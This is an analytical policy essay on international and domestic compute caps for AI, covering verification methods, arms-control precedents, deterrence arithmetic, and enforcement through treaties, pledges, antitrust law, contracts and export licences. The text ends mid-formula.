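### Chips that count their own work

Existing chips keep some usage records, but the chips' owner controls the computers that read those records and could change the figures. Another country would want records that the owner can't alter.

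*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes adding a separate "guarantee processor" to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that reacts to tampering. The processor would monitor data going to and from the chip, keep logs and add up FLOP across many chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that if someone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could no longer sign valid reports. In principle, inspectors could get the total they need to check a compute ceiling without seeing the model or the data.

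A related design gives every chip a licence that an authority must keep renewing. If the licence expires, the chip slows down or stops. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes building tamper-proof FLOP limits into chips, but acknowledges that such hardware isn't ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also rates the FLOP-counting design as needing research and development. Once it is ready, manufacturers could include it in new chips, but somebody would have to modify millions of old ones or monitor them in another way.

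### Are the tools ready?

The table shows roughly how far each method has come by late 2026.

| Method | State |
|---|---|
| Serial-number checks and inventory logs | In use for some exported chips |
| Spotting training from a chip's current | Tested in laboratories |
| Re-running samples of declared training | Research methods |
| Proving which model wrote a reply | Working prototype, too costly for every reply |
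| Recording a cluster's network traffic | Research designs |
| Hardware that counts its own FLOP | Needs research and development |

The plans for verifying compute are generally older than the tests. Kimpson traces the need for such checks to work by Yonadav Shavit in 2023 and by Baker and colleagues in 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four include monitoring chip activity both on the chip and from outside it, and four include a cryptographic proof of training.

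Assessments differ on how much governments could verify now. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by its scientific advisers, lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that can be verified today or in the near future. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who work alongside a company's employees, question them and examine the hardware could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, an overview by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools aren't ready. He writes that if countries agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites, though better tools would allow the data centres to be turned back on.

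These views conflict less than they appear to. Inspectors with free access to staff and buildings might well notice a run that occupies tens of thousands of chips for months. But that doesn't mean they could tell whether a country had used 9e27 or 1.1e28 FLOP on training in a year, as they would need to do to verify a ceiling of 1e28. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) analyses several possible agreements under pessimistic assumptions about both technology and politics, which seems right for countries that don't trust each other.

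### An audit from a company's own records

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen published the most detailed procedure for auditing a company's compute. It has four steps, and the company does most of the work.

The company first logs every job on its chips, recording the type of chip, the hours used and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log includes the code and data. For inference jobs, it includes the model and the amount of text, plus the conversations unless the company has promised the customer not to keep them. If an AI agent started a job, the log identifies the agent, because agents now start many jobs that no employee has looked at.

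Next, AI systems and people classify each job by whether it helps make models more capable. Chips that are switched off, broken or waiting in reserve form a separate category, which makes up 7% of the total in Dean and Larsen's example.

The company then publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its conversion rates and an estimate of its own error. It also describes about 30 projects that it has classified as not advancing capabilities, picked at random in proportion to the compute they use. Suppose 10% of the compute in this category went to capabilities research. The chance that the sample would include no misclassified project is 0.9^30, or about 4%. If only 2% were misclassified, the chance would be 55% for one report but tiny over a year of fresh samples. The check works only if readers can recognise a misclassified project from its description.

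Finally, an outside auditor checks the report. Dean and Larsen want false reports to have legal consequences, first by making the report part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later through financial disclosures or regulation. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check their own figures more carefully, to be sure they aren't lying.

Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to get around it. Executives could lie, or employees could deceive the executives. They worry most that a company could, without lying, rely on compute outside the audit or take a generous view of which research counts as harmless. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. But they also say that they published quickly and aren't very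 confident in any particular detail, and nobody has tested the method on a real company, so the 6% is better read as a target than as a result.

An error of 6% would be small enough for some limits. Dean and Larsen propose capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute. They roughly estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid self-improvement by AI) by a year. If the error is 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%. That is 40% more than the cap allows, but far below the 66% of compute that a company without a cap uses for this research in their example.

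The same error would be a serious problem for a limit on single runs. For the developer with 100,000 H100s, 6% of a year's compute is 7.5e25 FLOP, nearly as much as the final runs in the earlier table. An error of this size could therefore hide almost all of a company's most important training.

Governments would have to decide how much error they can accept, as arms controllers have had to. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismometers couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and both numbers were political rather than technical judgments about how much doubt to accept, as War on the Rocks recounts. The two sides didn't agree on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests. Inspections also give the other side a chance to learn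 secrets, and a full log of a company's research would contain many.

### Which caps could inspectors check?

A method that works for one kind of limit can be nearly useless for another.

| Limit | What inspectors need | How well they could check it now |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity cap | A chip count | Fairly well at large sites |
| Yearly ceiling on all compute | A chip count and electricity or utilisation data | Roughly |
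| Yearly ceiling on training compute | All of that, and a way to separate training from other work | Poorly for large developers |
| Per-run cap | A chip count for small owners, and for large ones a way to recognise and measure big runs | Well for small owners, poorly for large ones |
| Share cap | Complete logs and an auditor inside the company | Unknown until somebody tries it |

Inspectors checking compliance with a per-run cap would also have to notice when a developer splits a run into pieces that each stay under the limit. Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies could probably detect this in their customers' work. Their argument applies less well to a developer that owns its data centres, because the developer would have to detect its own violations.

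A country that trusts only chip counts could turn a ceiling on FLOP into a cap on chips. A party with 320,000 H100-equivalents can't exceed 1e28 FLOP a year even at full utilisation, so nobody has to inspect its workloads. At 40% utilisation, though, it would get only 4e27 FLOP a year for training and serving customers combined. To let it use 1e28, the drafters would have to allow 800,000 chips, which could perform 2.5e28 FLOP a year at full utilisation.

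## Can a ceiling restrain anyone when compliance cannot be checked?

Other countries probably couldn't prove that a country had exceeded a yearly ceiling on training compute by 10%, but the country might still comply. States have accepted several limits that nobody could check properly, obeying some and breaking others. Their compliance seems to have depended more on how much they wanted what was forbidden than on how the limit was worded.

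### When cheating pays

Take a party that cares only about its own advantage. It keeps to a limit when

gain from excess < chance of detection × loss from detection.

Suppose a party gains 10 units by cheating and loses 40 if it is caught. At a 25% chance of detection, the expected loss is 0.25 × 40 = 10, so cheating breaks even, and any higher chance deters it. If the loss is 200, a chance slightly above 5% is enough. If the loss is 8, the party cheats even when detection is certain.

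By this rule, a limit deters nobody if violations have no chance of being detected, but people other than inspectors can expose them. Suppose 200 engineers know about a secret training run, and each has a 0.2% chance of telling an outsider in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one talks that year is 1 − 0.998^200, or about 33%, which is above the 25% in the example. A government can lower that chance by choosing loyal people and telling most of them very little.

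Domestic law can also deter cheating. Where a treaty is part of that law, officials who want to exceed the limit have to persuade or deceive their own lawyers, auditors and staff. If that difficulty offsets 4 of the 10 units gained by cheating, the chance of detection needed to deter it falls from 25% to 15%, since (10 − 4) / 40 = 0.15. Reputational damage adds to the loss from being caught, because a government known for cheating on one treaty will find it harder to get another.

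The other side's response is often the largest part of what a violator loses. Lamberth and Scharre conclude in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a limit's legal status has little effect on whether it lasts, and that states mostly comply because they fear rivals will answer a violation in kind. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which one side's violations of the laws of war almost always led to violations by the other. Some restraint has rested only on a tacit understanding, as when the United States and the Soviet Union both held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War.

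But reciprocity works less well when countries can't check each other's compliance. A country can't respond to a violation it doesn't notice, and if it suspects one, it may exceed the limit itself as a precaution.

### Easy promises and hard ones

Many international lawyers think this arithmetic misdescribes how governments behave. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) starts from the assumption that states generally try to keep their treaties. Ministries follow the rule in force instead of constantly recalculating whether it benefits them, and an official who proposes to break it has to win an argument with colleagues. Governments also negotiate for years to get a treaty they can accept. When they fail to comply, the cause is often vague wording, a lack of money or staff, or the time it takes to change.

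On this view, a treaty needs an acceptable level of compliance rather than a perfect one. Drivers on American highways average perhaps ten miles an hour above the limit, and the police mostly leave them alone. Arms control has tolerated much more serious violations. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let each side build early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk, 700 km from the nearest border, pointing across Siberia. The Soviets claimed for years that the radar tracked objects in space, then admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. The United States complained throughout but never seriously considered leaving the treaty.

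Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accept that compliance with treaties is high but doubt that this means much. They imagine a school orchestra that loses three-quarters of its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes. The school board concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra has switched to easier pieces. States may similarly comply with their treaties because they sign easy ones. The paper therefore focuses on a treaty's "depth", which is how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. A shallow treaty can be legally binding and get perfect compliance without constraining what states do.

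Deeper treaties need heavier punishment, because each side gains more by breaking them. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that each start with tariffs of 100%. To sustain a 5% cut, each country must be ready to answer cheating with two periods of high tariffs. Even if the punishment lasts forever, they can sustain a cut of at most about 37%. A country that cheats must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained by cheating, which may be more or less than the harm it did to the other country.

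Several arms treaties look shallow by this standard. SALT II would have let each side increase its land-based missiles with multiple warheads by 40%, and its nuclear weapons overall by 50 to 70%. The Moscow Treaty also looks shallow, because Washington had announced its cut beforehand. START I required deeper cuts, but the Soviet political system was collapsing, so nobody knows what Moscow would have built without the treaty.

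Chayes and Chayes would answer that easy promises can lead to harder ones. In 1985 governments agreed only to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer. In a 1987 protocol they agreed to halve their use of CFCs, and by 1990 they had agreed to end it. Downs and colleagues find this example less convincing, because most of the early cuts came before the protocol took effect.

The Washington Naval Treaty offers evidence for both sides. It set deep limits, and the navies cheated. Two American aircraft carriers displaced nearly 36,000 tons instead of 33,000, and a Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by about 20%. But battleship building largely stopped for ten years. The treaty changed behaviour a great deal even though the reported totals were never quite accurate, which is roughly the best an unverifiable compute ceiling could achieve.

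### Why not just let the inspectors in?

If cheating is too unlikely to be detected, the obvious remedy is inspection, but states have usually refused it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that they refuse because inspections also expose military vulnerabilities. Someone who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack it. Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating without giving the other side a military advantage, and sometimes no level of access does both.

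In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches. Leaving aside the discount on future benefits, a deal without inspections can last if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is what the deal saves the two sides, and therefore the most the cheater could lose. G is the gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of trying. The bracketed term is the chance that the cheating is discovered, either because the other side detects the effort or because the finished weapon appears.

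With invented values of 40 for S, 100 for G and 2 for k, the table shows how good detection must be.

| Chance of success in one period (λ) | Detection needed (τ) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 30% | 57% |
| 40% | 92% |

The weapon is worth the same in every row. Faster success alone makes the deal much harder to sustain. Civilian uses make it harder still because violations are difficult to recognise. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect warships to be easier to limit without inspections than cyber weapons of similar importance. They also expect a limit of 100 nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons matter less when the other side has 100. By the same reasoning, a generous compute ceiling probably needs less monitoring than a ban on frontier training.

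Two historical cases offer some support. In the early 1930s Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1990s Iraq kept inspectors out of certain sites, including Saddam Hussein's palaces and his bodyguards' offices, although it had given up its banned weapons by 1996. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took Saddam's refusal as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

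Sometimes a narrower inspection solves the problem. In the talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself. The two sides agreed on more limited ones. At one Soviet factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

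Data centres are an awkward case because the same chips may serve customers, spies and the armed forces. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, describes a vicious circle in War on the Rocks. A country that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves doubt about its compliance. Politicians who dislike the deal use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of espionage. Better AI makes the problem worse because it can extract more secrets from the same data.

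### The Soviet germ programme

Four cases show what happened when states couldn't fully check a limit. The worst is the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its parties promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, though they could keep germs for vaccines and other peaceful purposes. The convention provided no inspectors. A country that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

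The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the Biological Weapons Convention required little further change from it. The convention required much more of the Soviet Union, which broke it almost at once. In the early 1970s the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that looked like a civilian drug enterprise. The whole weapons programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom apparently believed that the Americans were cheating too.

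Satellites could photograph the buildings but not the contents of the fermenters, and a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. US officials suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. Outsiders grasped the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

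This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on whistleblowers. If 30,000 people had each had a 0.2% annual chance of talking, about 60 would have talked each year. The Soviet state kept most of them ignorant of the purpose of their work and made talking extremely dangerous. Detection also did Moscow little harm, since the American accusations after Sverdlovsk brought no penalty that stopped the programme.

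Governments later tried to add verification, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) point out in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the convention still has no effective means of verification.

### Two presidents and their tactical weapons

The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 went much better, although they had even less legal force. On 27 September, weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons and remove tactical weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later, and Yeltsin added more in January 1992. The governments signed no treaty and agreed on no inspections or data exchange.

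The Americans finished their withdrawals by July 1992, and their allies could see this because many of the weapons had been on allied soil. By then, Russia had collected the tactical weapons from the other former Soviet republics. But nobody outside Russia could count the nuclear artillery shells in its bunkers or tell whether it destroyed the ones it had promised to. Estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 to more than 21,000 weapons. In 2004, American officials said that Russia had not fully kept its promises about ground-force weapons.

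Even so, recent estimates put Russia's stockpile at only 1,000 to 2,000 tactical weapons, so most of the old arsenal is gone. The gain from keeping these weapons was small in 1991, and perhaps negative, because they were portable, attractive to thieves, and scattered across a country that was falling apart. If a party would lose by keeping its weapons, it has reason to comply even with no risk of detection.

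Bush's promise probably did more to cause cuts than the Moscow Treaty did, because Gorbachev responded within days and would have found a unilateral withdrawal hard to defend to his generals. But both men had good reasons to cut even if the other did not. Later, as Russia's conventional army weakened, tactical weapons became more valuable to it and the old promises mattered less.

### A limit that honest states seemed to break

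In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT. The treaty did not take effect until 1990, but in 1976 both governments said they would respect the limit in the meantime.

Each could estimate the size of the other's tests with distant seismometers. The magnitude m of the tremor depends on the explosion's yield Y, in kilotons:

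m = a + b × log₁₀(Y)

But a and b depend on the rock. Seismologists have used about 3.92 and 0.81 for the American test site in Nevada, and 4.45 and 0.75 for the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, where old, cold rock absorbs less of the signal. A 150-kiloton test therefore has a magnitude of about 5.68 in Nevada and 6.08 in Kazakhstan. An analyst who applied the Nevada numbers to the Soviet test would get about 460 kilotons, three times the limit.

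American officials knew about the difference, but for years they corrected for it too little. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while many seismologists thought it had complied. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a test at close range, with cables buried near the explosion. The results supported a larger correction, and most experts now believe the Soviet Union had roughly kept to the limit. The two governments then agreed on detailed verification rules before the treaty took effect.

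Neither the simple rule for deterrence nor Coe and Vaynman's model accounts for false accusations. Suppose a party that cheats has a 40% chance of detection, and an honest party has a 20% chance of a false accusation that brings the same loss. Honesty then lowers the risk by only 20 percentage points. With a loss of 40, this reduces the expected loss by 8, which is less than the gain of 10 from cheating. Cheating is therefore the better choice, even though a 40% risk of detection would deter it if there were no false accusations.

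Compute estimates could easily produce false accusations. If inspectors assume 50% utilisation at a site that achieved 30%, they will overstate its compute by two-thirds. The negotiators of 1974 allowed for similar errors by agreeing that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

### New START after the inspectors left

New START had the best verification of the four, but inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2021 the two governments extended the treaty for five years without conditions. Some American experts had wanted a shorter extension that depended on new talks, according to *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA.

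In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in New START. It stopped sharing data but promised to stay within the treaty's limits until they expired. The United States then withheld its own data. Russia's last declaration, from September 2022, had listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit.

Satellites couldn't replace the warhead counts, and the State Department reported that it could no longer confirm Russian compliance. It thought Russia was probably close to the limit and might at times have exceeded it by a small number, but it saw no large increase. The central limit seems to have roughly held for almost six years without inspectors, including three without Russian data.

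Russia had little to gain from breaking the ceiling. With 1,549 warheads it could already destroy the United States, and another hundred wouldn't have changed that. A large increase would have prompted an American one, and the United States had more room on its missiles for extra warheads.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and as Shaw and colleagues note, nothing replaced it. Vladimir Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. The United States never formally accepted, and Trump called for a new treaty instead. Days after the expiry, Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Any remaining ceiling therefore has no legal force, inspections or data exchange, and depends entirely on each side's fear of the other's response.

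### Are AI gains more like warheads or germs?

A compute ceiling might last without much checking if extra compute is like extra warheads. It is less likely to last if a secret training run is more like a secret weapon, since the Soviet Union secretly continued its germ weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons.

The second is worrying partly because it can happen quickly. A developer with 100,000 H100s needs about 29 days to complete a run of 1e26 FLOP, so it could start after one quarterly inspection and finish well before the next. It could then copy the model to other sites, and nobody could reliably take it back. Russia, by contrast, can reverse a warhead violation by removing the surplus warhead from its missile. Daley says that a system which detects a forbidden run only at this stage provides information rather than warning.

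The gain from a secret training run could also reduce the loss from getting caught. Suppose a developer gains 30 from the run and loses 40 if caught, so that a detection chance above 75% would deter it. If the new model makes the developer rich or strong enough to withstand sanctions, the loss might fall to 20, and even certain detection would not be enough. Arms controllers rarely had to worry about this, because a few hidden warheads didn't protect a country from the consequences of hiding them.

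On the other hand, a lead in AI may not last. Lamberth and Scharre noted in 2023 that free equivalents of GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E had appeared after 14 and 15 months, respectively. If rivals can copy a model within about a year, cheating brings only a temporary advantage and a renewed race. Nobody knows how long a lead would last once AI does much of the research. This is probably the most important uncertainty in the argument, because a government that expects a permanent advantage will take risks that would deter one expecting a lead of a few months.

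An unverifiable yearly cap on total compute might last longer than an unverifiable ban on large runs, because a country that exceeds the cap by 10% gets only somewhat more of what it already has. Such a violation is closer to the example of the hundred extra warheads. But if AI speeds up its own development, even 10% more research compute could grow into a substantial lead.

### For and against AI arms control

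In July 2026, Dodge and Hochberg argued against any such deal in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They claim that China would cheat while American courts and regulators made American companies obey, and that a mutual slowdown would favour China because it is behind. They also argue that inspectors would have nothing useful to count, because the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign.

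They would rather deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise. They cite outside estimates that these chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years, and they think proper controls could achieve the longer end.

Their best point is the asymmetry between the American and Chinese legal systems, and the Soviet biological weapons programme illustrates it better than their own examples. An American company would have to hide a violation from prosecutors and journalists as well as from China, while a Chinese company that cheated with its government's approval would have far less to fear at home.

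Dodge and Hochberg's claim that computing time and electricity can't be inspected or capped is weaker, since inspectors can at least count chips and read meters. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section containing this argument and that they then edited it. The claim is also hard to reconcile with their own remedy, export controls. To keep chips out of China, American officials have to know where the chips are, and the article describes servers diverted through Singapore and Chinese users reaching restricted chips through the cloud. Export controls do have the advantage that China doesn't have to agree to them.

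Democracies might not act on a violation even if they found one. Dodge and Hochberg recall that the Allies knew Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles and did little. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank where Dodge works, similarly complains that Washington is "loath to call out" violations for fear of losing the agreement. The case of the Krasnoyarsk radar can be read either way, since Washington tolerated a clear breach for years, but the ban on large missile defences survived and the radar eventually came down.

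*Why Arms Control?* (Wolfsthal, 2020), by contrast, defends arms control, arguing that agreements between Washington and Moscow probably kept the nuclear race from getting worse. But it credits legally binding and verified agreements, so its argument gives little support for a ceiling that nobody can check.

Lamberth and Scharre think limits on some military uses of AI are feasible, and they see computing hardware as a promising point of control. A system that missed some chips could still work, because a violator needs large numbers of them to benefit. They are more doubtful about inspecting software, which its owner can change as soon as the inspectors leave. They also favour starting early, since armies give up weapons more readily before they depend on them, as with the bans on blinding lasers and on nuclear weapons on the seabed.

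Shaw and colleagues also want restraint before AI is built into nuclear and biological programmes. They helped organise a meeting of more than 100 experts in California in April 2026, which led to seven principles, including human control over the use of nuclear weapons. They concede that AI fits poorly with treaties that limit things states can define and monitor. The principles call for companies and governments to agree on conduct, but set no ceiling on compute.

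Under Daley's proposal, which falls between a principle and a cap, the United States and China would each declare any training run above an agreed size in advance and let the other monitor it. Neither would have to make its runs smaller. Daley wants scientists from both countries to test the monitoring tools together before negotiators fix their positions. The Group of Scientific Experts is a precedent. It spent two decades developing methods for checking a nuclear test ban, though AI negotiators won't have that long.

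A duty to declare training runs is easier to keep than a ceiling because a country that complies can still train whatever it wants. It gives up only secrecy, so it gains less by cheating. But a government that thinks it is about to win may want that secrecy. Daley accepts that a leader who expects a lasting advantage would have no reason to join.

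## How would a cap become a duty of companies, and what would follow a breach?

A compute treaty would put duties on governments. A company such as OpenAI could ignore a ceiling that its government had signed until Congress passed a law, an agency wrote the limit into a licence, a supplier put it in a contract, or the company promised to keep to it. Each route would let a different party punish a breach, and existing penalties are small for companies of this size. Governments would also have trouble punishing each other, as Canada showed when it left the Kyoto Protocol sixteen days before the period covered by its emissions budget ended.

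### Dividing a national total

Treaty drafters usually make each government responsible for its own companies. A signatory of the MIRI agreement may not train above the limit or let anyone in its jurisdiction do so, according to MIRI's summary. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to make the forbidden acts crimes at home, which Congress did in 1998. Such laws matter because courts often can't enforce a treaty directly. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that American courts can't enforce a treaty as domestic law unless Congress has implemented it or its terms make it directly enforceable.

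A national total is harder to pass on to companies than a ban, because a ban applies the same rule to every company, while a total has to be divided among them by the government. The European Union had this problem with the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that gave industrial countries budgets for their greenhouse gas emissions. The EU issued allowances to roughly 11,000 power stations and factories, and each site had to hand in one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emitted. From 2008, an operator without enough allowances paid €100 per missing tonne and still had to hand in the missing allowances the following year.

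A government with a ceiling of 1e28 FLOP could issue 10,000 permits for 1e24 FLOP each. At 40% utilisation, 1e24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours, which would cost $1.4 million at $2 an hour. If the fine for a missing permit were $1 million, a rich company would treat it as an extra rental charge. The European duty to make up the shortfall is therefore worth copying along with the fine.

The government would also have to decide who gets the permits. If it gave them out free in proportion to past use, it would protect today's leaders. If it auctioned them, the companies with the most money, which are largely the same ones, would buy the most compute.

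### A pledge that six companies signed

The quickest way to make a cap a duty is for companies to promise to keep to it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four safeguards for each company: internal controls on its models, a team that checks whether the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the rest. None of them limits compute. The psychologist Gary Marcus complained that the accord doesn't mention pacing, according to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.

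The accord has no legal force, sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise the companies (National Law Review, *Trump's AI Accord*), though Trump called it "morally binding". It also does not specify a common auditor or a single way of testing models (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that each company can still define the scope of its own oversight. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, called the arrangement "grading each other's homework", according to an AFP report in The Standard.

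The accord's main sentence begins "we believe each company should implement" the four safeguards, and the companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly. The most precise criticism comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, written by a former negotiator for CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States for security risks. CFIUS can require companies to sign agreements that reduce those risks, and by law the agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The negotiator writes that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody could show that a company had broken a sentence worded that way.

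CFIUS gets firmer wording because companies need its approval to complete a deal. The companies that signed the accord weren't asking for anything the government could refuse.

The criticism slightly understates what the companies promised. The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, states near the end that the companies "are committed to doing this". That could have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the agency could punish a laboratory for breaking a public promise.

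The FTC would struggle to prove that a company's controls weren't "robust". It could more easily prove that a company broke a pledge to use at most 1e27 FLOP in 2027, as long as the pledge included a counting rule and the FTC could obtain the company's logs. That would make a compute cap easier to enforce as a pledge than most safety promises. But a company could publicly withdraw its pledge before exceeding the cap, and then it would have deceived nobody. A pledge also covers only the companies that make it, and Microsoft, which develops its own models, didn't sign the accord.

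### May competitors agree on a cap?

A company gives up less by capping its compute if its rivals do the same, so it will want them to promise too. An agreement among rivals to do this can be illegal. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering its benefits. The EU's founding treaty specifically prohibits agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A shared compute cap would plainly limit technical development, and probably investment.

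In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, so they would apply to the result of training rather than the compute used. Altman endorsed the idea, though Pachocki gave no number for the limits.

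The developers would say that the limits are for safety. A society of engineers made a similar argument in the 1970s, when it forbade its members to compete on price, claiming that cheap engineering leads to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that defendants can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

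A court might well treat AI developers differently from the carmakers, because the carmakers held back a technology that protects people and the developers would be holding back one that may endanger them. But no company can be sure of that in advance, and in the United States private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

An agreed cap also creates a competition problem. Suppose the leading developer uses 1e27 FLOP a year and a rival uses 5e26 but is doubling every year. If both agree to a cap of 1e27, the leader gives up its own growth but ensures that the rival never overtakes it. Customers would wait longer for better models and might pay more for the existing ones.

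Companies can more safely cap their own compute without consulting each other, or lobby jointly for a law. A president's approval would not protect an agreement between them from antitrust law. In a 1940 case about oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, the Supreme Court held that the tacit approval of government officials gave them no immunity. Congress can grant protection, as the Defense Production Act does for voluntary agreements that companies make under a government-supervised procedure. In August 2026 Tim Schnabel and Dan Crane published what they called a "targeted bipartisan proposal" on antitrust uncertainty and AI security collaboration, which appears in Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence Archive*. If a statute imposed the cap, the antitrust problem would mostly disappear, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than an agreement with each other.

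### Contracts

A cloud company already measures how long its customers use each chip in order to bill them. It could therefore promise a government or an investor to stop supplying a developer after an agreed number of chip-hours. Unfortunately, the cloud company earns more when the developer uses more.

Contract law has further weaknesses here. Ordinarily only the parties can sue, and they can recover only what the breach cost them, but a supplier loses nothing when its customer trains too large a model. The parties could agree on damages in advance, but American courts won't enforce a sum far out of proportion to the likely loss.

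Government pressure on one of the parties may work better than the contract. In early November 2026, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after American officials expressed concern, according to ChinaTalk. The officials did not need a right to sue under the lease, because their government controls the chip exports that Oracle's foreign data centres depend on.

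### Licences and the November export rule

A licence gives the government something to withhold. In June 2026, two of the most capable American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos, went offline worldwide for 18 days because of the US government (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence*, which argues for a much broader ban, attributes the shutdown to export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models.

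The episode showed how much power a licence gives a government over a developer, and how badly the government can use it. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argues that Washington's supposedly voluntary testing programme had become a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, including the officials who ran it. A numerical cap would at least avoid that fault, because a developer could work out for itself whether it complied.

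The closest thing to a compute limit in an American licence is the export rule that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to a data centre abroad if it gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. TPP stands for total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × number of bits

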